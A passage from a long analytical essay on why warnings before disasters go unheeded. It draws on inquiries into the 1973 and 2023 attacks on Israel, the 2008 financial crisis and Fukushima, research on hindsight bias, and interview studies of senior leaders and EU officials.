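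The government has since closed a unit of this kind, the Strategic Futures Group. The group wrote *Global Trends*, a report on the next 15 to 20 years that had appeared every four or five years since 1997. Earlier editions had identified possibilities such as global pandemics, Pillar notes in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, a column reposted by QOSHE. Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, eliminated the group in August 2025 as part of cuts that would reduce her office from nearly 2,000 staff in February to about 1,300, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Her office said that the draft of the next edition broke professional standards to promote a political agenda. Former officials said the group was closed because the report's warnings about climate change had become an obstacle to the administration's support for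 fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

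## Other official inquiries and the problem of hindsight

A warning can fail because analysts don't believe it, because their superiors never hear of it, or because the people with authority to act delay. The 9/11 Commission found examples of each. Inquiries into the surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023, the financial crisis of 2008 and the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 also found that someone had described the danger beforehand, but the warnings failed at different points.

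### Israel in 1973 and 2023

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. The Agranat Commission (1974), which the Israeli cabinet set up in November 1973, found that Military Intelligence had received numerous warnings and misread them. The agency's leaders held to the belief, which Israelis came to call "the conception", that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to cripple Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. So they took the Egyptian build-up for an exercise and the Syrian one for a defensive measure. On October 5 they still rated the probability of war as "low", or even "lower than low".

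By then, five of the six senior analysts of Egyptian and Syrian affairs thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders did not know this. Only one body evaluated intelligence, so the chief of staff, the defense minister and the prime minister all relied on the same estimate. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, note that a junior officer, Binyamin Siman-Tov, had also reported that the Egyptian exercises were a cover for an assault. Within Military Intelligence, the warning did not get from the people who studied the evidence to those who signed the estimate.

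Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*, argues that the commissioners blamed the error about Egypt's intentions when Israel's confidence in its regular army did more harm. All governments plan on assumptions, and the one about Egypt came from a well-placed Egyptian source. About 36 hours before the war, Israel's leaders stopped relying on the estimate that war was unlikely, yet they did not call up the reserves because they trusted the regular army to block any attack. The Commission's own evidence supports Oren's argument, since the army had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone. It had none because the head of Military Intelligence had promised enough warning to mobilize. Even (2019), in *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, is kinder to the chief of staff, David Elazar, who put the regular army on high alert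 the day before the war and reinforced the front line.

Fifty years later, on October 7, 2023, the Palestinian Islamist group Hamas broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had learned of an invasion plan as early as 2018 but had not considered it realistic, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). Military Intelligence obtained a more detailed version, known in Israel as Jericho Wall, in May 2022. Bergman and Goldman reported in *Israel knew Hamas' attack plan more than a year ago* that officials considered the document, which was about 40 pages long, aspirational and too difficult for Hamas to carry out.

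The plan then moved slowly through the army. In July 2022 a senior officer ordered preparations for a war based on it, but no one acted on the order, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes a Southern Command paper from that November that gave a large above-ground assault one page out of about 60 and called it a "raid". Nobody told Herzi Halevi about the plan when he became chief of staff in January 2023. Some officers who reviewed it that year did not know that its core dated from 2018, so they could not see how long Hamas had been working on it.

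A noncommissioned officer in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, noticed that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. "It is no longer a plan only on paper", she wrote in an email quoted by IDA, an American defense research institute. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer had dismissed her concerns as a "completely imaginary scenario", according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. When she warned again in late September, he put off the discussion until after the Sukkot holiday. The army had set up red teams to question its assumptions about Hamas, but they largely agreed with the prevailing view that the group did not want escalation.

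The planners' worst case helps to explain their disbelief. Zitun reports that Southern Command expected at most about 70 attackers at two places, and ynet says several dozen at six to eight places, but about 5,000 came. Jones and Pinfold note that the producers of *Fauda*, an Israeli television thriller, had rejected a script in which Hamas stormed the fence because they also found it implausible. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*, Halevi said in November 2026 that commanders had ranked Iran as the greatest danger, followed by the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and then Hamas, but he still called the attack preventable.

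The army's own investigators gave conflicting accounts of what it had known. In February 2025, one of its inquiries reported that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack. *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack* (Sasipornkarn, 2025) quotes an official who told reporters, "We did not even imagine such a scenario". Nine months later, a panel under a retired general, Sami Turgeman, reviewed 25 of the inquiries and concluded that a lack of information had not caused the surprise. *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025) lists the panel's six main causes, including a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall. The official's remark is hard to reconcile with that written plan, which was in the army's files, though the first inquiry may have meant only that nobody knew the date. *The verdict is clear* (Shoval, 2025) reports a common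 criticism of the original investigations, that the chief of staff was in effect investigating himself.

It is less clear what politicians knew. Jones and Pinfold found no evidence that anyone had told them of the plan, but ynet later reported that it came to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's attention in 2018. Military panels have no mandate to settle this. *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Israeli parliament voted 65 to 50 on November 25, 2026, to advance a bill for a state commission, and that the bill must pass three more readings. Critics of the government warn that the delay makes lost evidence and confused testimony more likely, according to Helm's *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (2026).

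### The financial crisis

In November 2008, soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the crisis coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a forum on her question and sent her a letter in July 2009. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy, who signed it, mainly blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

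The letter summarized a discussion among experts, who had no power to demand documents or testimony. It also contains evidence against its best-known phrase. Besley and Hennessy wrote that many people did foresee the crisis, though not its exact form or timing, and that the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements had repeatedly warned that markets were underpricing risk. These warnings were public, so they were not blocked before reaching senior people. But those who received them were each responsible for only one part of the system, and few wanted to end a boom. One large bank reputedly had 4,000 risk managers, but they looked at particular loans and securities.

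*Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reproduces forecasts that Lehman's analysts made in August 2005 for a pool of risky mortgages. The analysts expected losses of 5.6% in their central case and about 17% if house prices fell by 5% a year for three years, a scenario they called a "meltdown" and gave a 5% chance. They had understood what a fall in prices would do, and their main error was to think it so unlikely. Their estimate was not absurd, because American house prices had not fallen nationwide on that scale since the Great Depression. But even a 5% chance was high enough to matter to a bank that had borrowed heavily to hold such mortgages.

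A different explanation is that financiers knew the danger and kept quiet because the boom paid well. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested this by tracing the home purchases of 400 mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securitization. If the managers had expected a crash, they should have sold their houses or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought particularly aggressively. They seem to have believed in the boom, although the study does not cover the executives above them.

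The official American inquiry was more critical. Six of the ten members of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the crisis had been avoidable and that leaders in finance and government had ignored warnings. The other four dissented.

### Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The flood cut power to the reactors' cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for waves of about six meters. The ground around the four worst-hit reactors was ten meters above the sea.

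In 2002, a government earthquake panel said that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers took a model of the earthquake that had caused a deadly tsunami farther north in 1896, moved it to the sea off Fukushima, and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 meters at the plant. They presented the result in June to Sakae Muto, a senior nuclear executive. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the method before TEPCO committed to new defenses. The matter was still unresolved when TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

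This warning got further than most. Engineers produced it, managers passed it up, and an executive with real authority heard it within weeks. It was lost when he postponed a decision for years, much as the Israeli officer had done for days.

An independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament interviewed 1,167 people about the Fukushima accident and reported in July 2012. It called the accident "profoundly manmade" and said that people could and should have foreseen and prevented it. The commission blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and regulators who were too close to the industry. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the site could cut all power there. This suggests that the problem was incentives more than a lack of imagination, since new safety requirements could have brought TEPCO extra costs, lawsuits and idle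 reactors.

Japanese courts drew milder conclusions from much of the same evidence. A Tokyo court acquitted Muto and two other executives of criminal negligence in 2019, partly because it doubted that the 2002 forecast was reliable enough to require them to shut the plant. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. In a separate 2022 ruling, it found the state not liable for damages. The majority reasoned that a seawall built to the 2008 estimate would probably have failed, because the real tsunami was much larger and came from a different direction. One judge dissented, arguing that the authorities could also have required watertight protection for vital equipment. Waterproofing would have been useful against waves of many sizes, and TEPCO did not need to settle the scientific dispute before starting it.

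### How much hindsight distorts judgment

Everyone who served on these inquiries knew the outcome of the events they were investigating. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how such knowledge affects judgment in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, students in Israel read a short passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group learned nothing about the result. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

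Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory got 21% from students who did not know the result and 38% from those told that the Gurkhas had won. The groups read the same passage and most of the reported outcomes were false, so the higher estimates could not have come from better knowledge of the war. Fischhoff then asked other participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but they still gave the reported outcome too high a chance.

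Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision closer to the work of an inquiry. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Others saw otherwise similar evidence but also learned that the city had gone without the precaution and that a flood had followed. Of this group, 57% found the city negligent. Warning them about hindsight made no significant difference.

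Hindsight bias is usually modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. The bias was stronger for events that had happened, as disasters under investigation have, than for events that had not. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than about 65% of people who do not. Chen, Feldman and colleagues (2021) repeated one of Fischhoff's original experiments with 890 people and found a larger difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

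An effect of this size could make a reasonable decision look negligent when the evidence was close. It cannot account for the existence of Jericho Wall or the 15.7-meter calculation, because people wrote both down beforehand. Most laboratory tasks take minutes, while commissioners spend months or years with survivors and evidence of the damage. The experiments do not show whether this longer exposure makes the bias worse or careful work with documents reduces it.

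### Ignored warnings that came to nothing

Even investigators with no hindsight bias would have a skewed sample, because governments set up inquiries after disasters. Suppose that 20 inquiries look into 20 disasters and find an ignored warning in 18 of them. They would have the same findings whether organizations had ignored 200 such warnings in those years or 200,000, but disaster would have followed 9% of the dismissals in the first case and fewer than one in 10,000 in the second.

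It can be hard to tell which warnings were false. According to ynet, Hamas came close to carrying out its plan at least twice in the two years before October 2023, and Israeli intelligence did not notice either time. If an analyst had raised the alarm then, colleagues would probably have counted it as a false alarm, even though the analyst would have been right about what Hamas intended. Historians also disagree about the Israeli alert of spring 1973, which is often cited as the false alarm that cost Elazar his credibility. *The collapse of the Israeli intelligence's conception* argues that Israel called up reserves that spring for an Independence Day parade and not out of any fear of war.

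Researchers can avoid part of the hindsight problem by studying places where nothing went wrong. *The Fukushima Disaster and Japan's Nuclear Plant Vulnerability in Comparative Perspective* (Lipscy, Kushida and Incerti, 2013) compares 89 coastal nuclear plants around the world on measures including elevation, seawalls and backup power. Japanese plants were relatively poorly protected by international standards, and older plants and those owned by the largest utilities seemed especially exposed. This supports the Diet commission's view that the weakness went beyond one executive's decision. It also means other owners had taken similar risks but faced no inquiry because they had no accident.

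### Acting on warnings that proved wrong

In early 1976 a new swine flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population, and more than 40 million people were vaccinated that autumn. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the program in December after reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, which struck roughly one additional person for every 100,000 vaccinated.

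*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a review written for the government, found that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from about 2% to 20%, but nobody had given them to President Ford. Even a 2% chance could justify a great deal of preparation against a disease that might kill hundreds of thousands of people, so the absence of a pandemic does not prove that Ford was wrong to prepare. Neustadt and Fineberg's stronger criticism was that officials had made a single decision to produce the vaccine and give it to everyone, when they could have produced it first and waited for signs that the virus was spreading. Officials had also set no conditions for changing their minds.

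The judgment that Iraq had banned weapons did far more damage. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had treated missing evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding something. Many remembered underestimating Iraq's nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War. Britain's Butler Review (2004) found that British assessments had also tended to overcorrect for past errors.

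In *Reports, Politics, and Intelligence Failures*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2006) criticized the official investigators for assuming that a wrong conclusion must come from bad reasoning. He thought careful analysts would still have judged that Iraq probably had some weapons, but with much less confidence. That might not have prevented the war, but it would have given leaders a more honest account of the risk they were taking. The case also suggests that analysts who learn from inquiries never to dismiss a frightening possibility may stop looking for evidence that it is false.

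### What inquiries can establish

Inquiries are best at establishing who knew what and when. Many have powers that scholars lack. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry, for example, can compel people to testify and hand over documents. A dated memo stays the same after the outcome is known, although investigators still choose which memos to quote. Such records can show that TEPCO's executives had the tsunami estimate in 2008, or that Israel's chief of staff in 2023 had never heard of the plan in his own army's files. They can also reveal inexpensive precautions that officials had no good reason to delay.

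An inquiry into one disaster cannot show how often dismissing a warning is a mistake. It also cannot directly measure how likely the disaster was beforehand, so the claim that it "should have been foreseen" involves a judgment that investigators cannot settle from the documents alone. To test that judgment, they would need the other warnings from the same files. An Israeli state commission could collect every enemy attack plan that Military Intelligence obtained between 2018 and 2023, and the army's response to each. Readers who did not know the outcome could then try to pick out the true warning, although Jericho Wall is now so famous that it would be hard to disguise.

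## Interviews with senior leaders since 2014

Inquiries can recover a memo and the date an official received it, but they often struggle to establish why the official did nothing. People who have held such jobs may explain this more freely in private. *Thinking the Unthinkable*, an interim report from early 2016 by Nik Gowing and Chris Langdon, set out what 60 senior figures had told them in confidence about why events kept surprising leaders. Gowing had presented the news on the BBC's international channel until 2014, and Langdon, a former television producer, worked on conflict resolution.

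Gowing and Langdon concluded that leaders often had some warning but did not want to act on it. Other researchers have since studied two of the same surprises, Russia's seizure of Crimea and the rise of Islamic State, by comparing interviews with dated documents. They also heard that officials feared for their careers, but their evidence suggests that Crimea was a more genuine surprise than Gowing and Langdon allowed.

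### The interviews of 2015

Gowing and Langdon began their study to find out whether five events of 2014 had exposed failings in senior leaders. In February, Russia began seizing Crimea from Ukraine. In April, the World Health Organization rejected warnings from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières about Ebola in West Africa. In June, the jihadist group Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, and oil prices began a fall of about 60%. In November, hackers attacked Sony Pictures.

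The interviewers considered convening a panel but decided leaders would be less frank in front of their peers. They hoped 15 people would agree to talk, and 60 did, between February and July 2015. The interviews were one-to-one, lasted up to 90 minutes and were off the record, although a few people later asked to speak publicly. For the first 30 to 40 minutes, the interviewers encouraged each person to describe the pressures of the job and tried not to steer the conversation. They usually shared their interim findings in the last third and asked for a reaction.

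### Nine reasons

When Gowing and Langdon asked senior leaders why it was so hard to think about "unthinkable" events, nine words and phrases kept coming up. Gowing and Langdon do not report how many leaders used each one, and some of the nine overlap.

Almost everyone mentioned a lack of time, which appears in the list as "being overwhelmed by multiple, intense pressures". One senior civil servant did not even have time to dictate a note of a meeting's decisions. "Cognitive overload and dissonance" is a related complaint. A behavioral economist said that people are "not good at complexity" and avoid questions that take great mental effort. "Dissonance" here seems to refer to leaders who admitted weaknesses in private and hid them in public, rather than to its usual meaning, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

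Two company chairs doubted that leaders were so overwhelmed. One called the civil servant's excuse "silly". The other thought people were unwilling to think about what could happen, and perhaps kept busy because the subject scared them. If that chair was right, giving leaders more free time would not help much.

"Institutional conformity" begins with recruitment and promotion. Managers, officials and military officers "advance by doing the conventional very well", one public servant said, so the people who reach the top have had little practice at anything else. Interviewees loosely called the resulting like-mindedness "groupthink". One complained that top executives dine and take holidays together and end up as "clones". A former adviser to a British prime minister said that leaders who have sometimes been right when their advisers were wrong come to believe they are right about everything.

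Paul Polman, then chief executive of Unilever and one of the few to speak on the record, said of "risk aversion" that executives take fewer risks the more they earn. A senior health and safety regulator said that everybody wants to see green lights on a risk register, the list of dangers that an organization tracks. "Fear of career-limiting moves" applies more to subordinates. A government science adviser warned that civil servants who depart from the expected policy are sidelined. Michael Ignatieff, a Harvard professor and former politician, pointed out that officials suffer badly for predicting a disaster that does not happen. Reluctance to warn can therefore be a sensible response to how organizations treat false alarms.

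Resistance to warnings did not always come from ministers. A senior diplomat who had foreseen much of the crisis with Russia was repeatedly told to "pipe down", but then went directly to ministers and got "a very fair hearing". The resistance in that case came from somewhere between the diplomat and the ministers. Similarly, Israeli analysts' doubts in 1973 never reached the cabinet.

The other three reasons concern people who resist what they have already heard. Aron Cramer, the head of a business association, described "wilful blindness" as explaining away facts that would force people to act against their own interests. On "denial", a former foreign minister recalled people in 2014 staring at the television and insisting that the news could not be true because it did not fit their assumptions. "Reactionary mind-sets" has the least testimony of its own, and the closest is a retired public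 servant's remark that the people at the top "want no change and want to keep their position".

These labels can hide important differences. Gowing and Langdon treat the 2008 financial crisis as an example of denial, but one of their witnesses, a senior analyst of the crisis, told them that financiers in London "weren't remotely in denial". They knew the market was overheating and expected to get out before it crashed. Better evidence may help people in denial, but people who are gambling deliberately already have the evidence and need a different incentive.

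### "Unpalatable" or "unthinkable"

Many interviewees, especially those from public service, objected to the word "unthinkable". They preferred "unpalatable", because many of the dangers had been "black elephants", meaning that people inside the organization already knew about them. A leading economist distinguished between a danger that nobody saw and one that the people who needed to act "didn't want to hear" about. Gowing and Langdon came to agree that "unpalatable" was, on balance, the better word for the prominent cases they had examined.

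A former diplomat explained how an unpalatable danger becomes a surprise. Prudent ministers put off a costly decision until the last safe moment, because the problem may go away first, but they sometimes misjudge when that moment is. Waiting can be sensible, since a minister may learn something useful or avoid paying for a false alarm, but it is a mistake to wait without knowing how long the preparations will take.

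The evidence that leaders had advance notice is strong for Ebola, since a respected charity had given a specific warning and an international agency had rejected it. The evidence is weaker for Crimea. Some people had identified signs of what Russia intended, but no intelligence agency in NATO's 28 member states shared evidence that its allies could act on. It is also weaker for the fall in oil prices. Gowing and Langdon assert that there were signals but don't describe any, and elsewhere they write that prices fell with no apparent early warning from Saudi Arabia.

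Most interviewees believed the world had become much harder to lead in. Others saw nothing new. "Wasn't it ever thus?" asked one business leader, and a senior British official said uncertainty had always been "the nature of the game". Ignatieff cautioned against thinking current events were uniquely hard to imagine, because earlier leaders had also faced the unthinkable. Wim Van der Stede of the London School of Economics suggested that change might be speeding up but the tools for dealing with it were improving too, so the gap between the two might be no wider than before.

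Interviews with today's leaders cannot settle this disagreement without answers to similar questions from leaders of the 1970s, who had to cope with an oil embargo and the surprise attack on Israel. The majority's view also suits those who hold it. A leader who has just missed a major event would probably welcome Gowing and Langdon's conclusion that leaders have not necessarily failed by the standards that brought them to the top, and that "the world has moved on dramatically".

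If leaders know about a danger but dislike what it would require of them, better forecasts will not be enough. Interviewees suggested red teams, outside experts and more "awkward" people on company boards, but their own experience was discouraging. A former top civil servant had seen outsiders "completely marginalised by the system". A German diplomat said the defense ministry's planning staff had reported directly to the minister for some forty years before the ministry turned it into an ordinary department, where nonconformist views bring less reward. One company chairman liked having one nonconformist on the board but thought two or three would make it dysfunctional. Gowing and Langdon acknowledge that their proposals are untested.

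### The book and later work

In *Groupthink is depriving the West of vision*, published in May 2016, Gowing and Langdon (2016) applied their argument to politics, writing that until a few weeks earlier companies and governments had not even been considering a British vote to leave the European Union or a Trump presidency. Both happened within six months. The article was timely, but calling an outcome possible is a much weaker achievement than giving it a probability.

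Two years later, in *Finding purpose in an ever-changing world*, Gowing and Langdon (2018) recalled suggesting that Donald Trump could be nominated and then elected. The 2016 article, however, had already described Trump as the presumptive Republican candidate. This small slip makes the original suggestion sound bolder than it was, and it shows how easily people remember a forecast as better than it was once they know the outcome.

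The 2018 book, *Thinking The Unthinkable*, extended the research and asked whether such failures come from human frailty or from the way organizations work. Its publisher refers to "hundreds of interviews and conversations". LMC's *Thinking the Unthinkable* (2018), which promoted a conference session on the book, left out the conversations and advertised new data from "hundreds of interviews with world leaders". The difference matters because a chat at a conference differs from a confidential 90-minute interview. In 2016 the two men had counted their 60 interviews separately from the hundreds of people they had met at conferences.

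The project has since become a business as well as a study. Gowing directs a company called Think Unthinkable Ltd, according to RUSI's *Dr Nik Gowing*, and hosts a podcast. Langdon's biography from Creative Bureaucracy, a festival for public officials, lists two European Commission departments among his recent clients. According to the same biography, the project has more than 5,000 pages of interview transcripts, including interviews with both current and younger leaders. The transcripts could be valuable if other researchers could count and compare the answers, but the promise of confidentiality makes that difficult.

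According to Gowing's own biography from Creative Bureaucracy, the effects of COVID-19 "have confirmed all the project's warnings to leaders". The project's main warning was that leaders should expect more shocks and were not ready for them. Almost any large, badly handled shock would confirm that, so the pandemic was a weak test of the warning.

### Weaknesses of the interviews

The interviewers relied on what leaders reported about themselves, and people's jobs can give them reasons to misremember how surprised they were. *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) argues that intelligence analysts may play down their surprise because it implies that they did their job badly, while decision-makers may exaggerate theirs because it excuses their failure to act on a danger they had thought possible. Both groups may do this without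 lying. Gowing and Langdon spoke mostly to people at or near the top, so their interviews probably contain more exaggerated surprise than understated surprise.

The study also has no comparison group. Suppose 50 of the 60 interviewees had blamed people's fear of harming their careers. That fear may be just as common in organizations that heed warnings, in which case it would not explain why others ignore them. To find out, the interviewers would have needed to ask the same questions of leaders who had acted on an early warning, and preferably also of some who had dismissed a warning that came to nothing.

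Sharing the interim findings near the end was a reasonable way to look for objections, and the two chairs who rejected the complaint about time show that some people did object. But a busy guest who hears a plausible theory from a well-informed host may just agree with it. Gowing and Langdon could have reduced this problem by counting only the reasons people gave in the first 40 minutes, before hearing anyone else's. They also did not try to relate their findings to earlier research on leadership, explaining that they lacked the time and that an Amazon search for books on the subject had returned at least 158,000 results. So they used terms such as groupthink without checking whether their cases met the usual definitions.

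The Chartered Institute of Management Accountants helped to fund the research and introduced the interviewers to senior executives. One of its directors praised the study's rigor in a foreword, and the report presents the institute's accounting principles as a possible remedy. The testimony may still be accurate, but the sample leaned toward people the interviewers and their sponsors could reach, so it cannot show how common any of the nine reasons is among leaders in general.

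### Checking testimony against documents

Christoph Meyer, a professor at King's College London, began by doubting the usual story that leaders ignore good warnings. He wondered whether earlier writers had exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is to know whom to believe, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019). In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto examined warnings from officials, journalists and charities before the conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They compared how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organizations received these warnings.

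They concluded that it is too simple to blame leaders for lacking receptivity or political will, because whether a warning persuades anyone also depends on the type of conflict, the political situation, and the relationship between the person giving the warning and the person receiving it. In 2008, for example, Peter Semneby, a Swedish diplomat who represented the European Union in the region, warned about Georgia. His colleagues partly discounted his warning because of his nationality and his association with Carl Bildt, the Swedish foreign minister, whom they considered a hawk on Russia. They had some reason to allow for a known bias, but a country that worries about Russia may also know more about it, and Semneby's warning was correct.

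All four conflicts broke out, so the book's sample, like those of official inquiries, includes no false alarms. The book partly makes up for this weakness by comparing several governments and organizations that faced the same conflict.

Ikani and colleagues developed a method for judging surprise based on this work and a later project. They drew on more than 170 interviews over 11 years, official documents and press reports. They distinguish how surprised officials were from whether the surprise was excusable. A "perfect" surprise is an event that officials had not considered. A "significant" surprise is one they had considered but thought impossible or very unlikely, and a "partial" surprise is one they had thought possible but unlikely. The researchers also assess how many features of the event were unexpected and how widely the surprise spread among analysts and decision-makers.

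To decide whether a surprise was excusable, they ask whether analysts' warnings were accurate, timely and convincing, and whether decision-makers paid attention, kept an open mind and accepted sound analysis. They lower their expectations if the event was hard to diagnose, if officials had few resources, or if another crisis or an unstable government was distracting them. They would judge an official less harshly for ignoring a vague warning from a source with a poor record than for ignoring a clear warning from a trusted source.

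In *What lessons to learn for intelligence production and use*, Meyer, Michaels and colleagues (2021) applied this scale to Germany. They traced experts' claims over time in hundreds of public sources and interviewed about 30 analysts, policymakers and outside experts.

| Event | Degree of surprise in Germany |
|---|---|
| Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, drops an agreement with the EU, and mass protests follow (from November 2013) | Partial |
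| Islamic State moves into the Iraqi cities of Fallujah and Ramadi | Partial |
| Yanukovych proves to have little support and flees (February 2014) | Significant |
| Russia seizes and annexes Crimea (February to March 2014) | Near perfect |
| Russia destabilizes and intervenes in eastern Ukraine (from spring 2014) | Partial |
| Islamic State captures Mosul as the Iraqi army withdraws (June 2014) | Partial |
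| A massacre of Yazidis makes Iraq a priority for German policy (August 2014) | Significant |

Gowing and Langdon described both Crimea and the rise of Islamic State as unpalatable. For Germany, the word fits the fall of Mosul better than it fits Crimea. Experts had given early warnings about Iraq, but German politicians had taken little interest in the country, for reasons that went back to 2003, and they were also occupied with the war in Ukraine. Berlin also relied heavily on American and British assessments, which were too positive about the Iraqi army.

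Germans knew that Crimea mattered to Russia and that Moscow could see the EU agreement as a threat, but very few had considered that Russia might annex the peninsula. Russia had kept its plans within a small circle and had not told even its own senior diplomats. The annexation therefore comes closer to a danger that nobody had conceived of, although German officials had also neglected to plan for different scenarios and tended to discount warnings from Poland and Sweden.

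### Bad news in Brussels

*The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy* (Ikani and Meyer, 2022) examines the EU's institutions by comparing the Ukraine crisis with the Arab uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. Ikani and Meyer first drew up timelines of what experts had said in public and how officials had responded, then interviewed 55 people, mostly EU officials, about what had happened in private. They sought interviewees with conflicting views to limit the effects of hindsight.

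They tested five explanations. Interference by member states and a hierarchical culture that discouraged bad news each played a large role in both surprises. Divisions between EU institutions mattered moderately in the Arab case and a great deal in Ukraine. Shared liberal beliefs, such as the idea that trade benefits everyone, played a moderate role in Ukraine and none in the Arab case. A shortage of secret intelligence, which earlier writers had emphasized, explained little, since the United States and Britain collected far more of it and did not foresee these events any better.

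The EU's intelligence center had anticipated key features of the Arab uprisings about three years early. Few people received its paper, and the words "worst case scenarios" in the title implied that the events were unlikely. In late 2010, EU officials in Tunis sent increasingly worried reports that President Ben Ali's regime would not last. One said of colleagues in Brussels that "they were not listening". Officials who criticized a country also risked angering member states that were friendly with its government. Some governments had gotten countries removed from the EU's draft list of places to watch.

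Several officials reported direct pressure. One had to place warnings about Tunisia between more positive messages. Another, who worked on Ukraine, said a superior had asked them to withdraw an outspoken report so that the people in charge could claim never to have received it. The official refused. Ikani and Meyer could not confirm these stories from documents or other interviews, but they heard enough such stories to conclude that the culture was at fault.

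This agrees with what Gowing and Langdon heard about career-limiting moves from a different group of people. Their interviewees were leaders, who had reason to describe themselves as overwhelmed, while many of the EU interviewees were lower-ranking officials, who had reason to remember warning their superiors. Both groups gave accounts that flattered themselves, but both also described a fear of bringing bad news, so the fear was probably real, though how much difference it made is less certain.

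The researchers published several of the timelines, which are listed in King's College London's *INTEL publications*, so their work is easier to check than most interview studies. But the EU study covers only two events, both surprises. It includes no case in which the same institutions saw a crisis coming, the same gap as in the 2015 interviews.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested more clearly whether leaders will believe an unwelcome warning. The United States had greatly improved its intelligence on Russian military plans after 2014, and it began warning of the attack, publicly and privately, about four months ahead. After those warnings, nobody could say this time that the invasion had been unimaginable. Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, later said that Brussels had been "quite reluctant to believe" the Americans. This disbelief does not prove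 bad faith, since the mistaken American judgment about Iraq's weapons in 2002 had given Europeans a reason to be careful.

The researchers recommend channels through which junior officials can dissent, protection for their careers, and a clearer separation between the people who analyze a danger and those who make policy on it. They have not tested whether these measures work. Ikani (2022) also notes in *What three crises can teach us* that organizations forget lessons over time. After the fall of the Shah of Iran in 1979, a British review found that the embassy in Tehran had grown too close to the regime and had missed warning signs on the street. Three decades later, European intelligence agencies with long-standing ties to North African governments made similar mistakes before the Arab uprisings.

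## Experiments on how individuals react to unfamiliar danger

Leaders' accounts of why they ignored a warning are hard to check because nobody can rerun the events with one pressure removed. Psychologists can test such explanations more directly by exposing different people to the same danger and changing one condition at a time. Most of their experiments expose students to smoke or ask them to make small gambles. Disaster researchers have also interviewed people who escaped real emergencies. The results explain some of the delay and complacency that inquiries describe, though deciding whether to leave a building is very different from deciding on an organization's budget.

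### Normalcy bias and milling

Normalcy bias is a term from disaster research for the tendency to read signs of danger as ordinary and to expect things to go on as before. In *The continuity principle*, Omer and Alon (1994) used it to mean underestimating the chance of a disaster or the disruption it would cause. Both were reserve officers in the Israeli army's mental health service and had helped coordinate the agencies that dealt with Gulf War victims.

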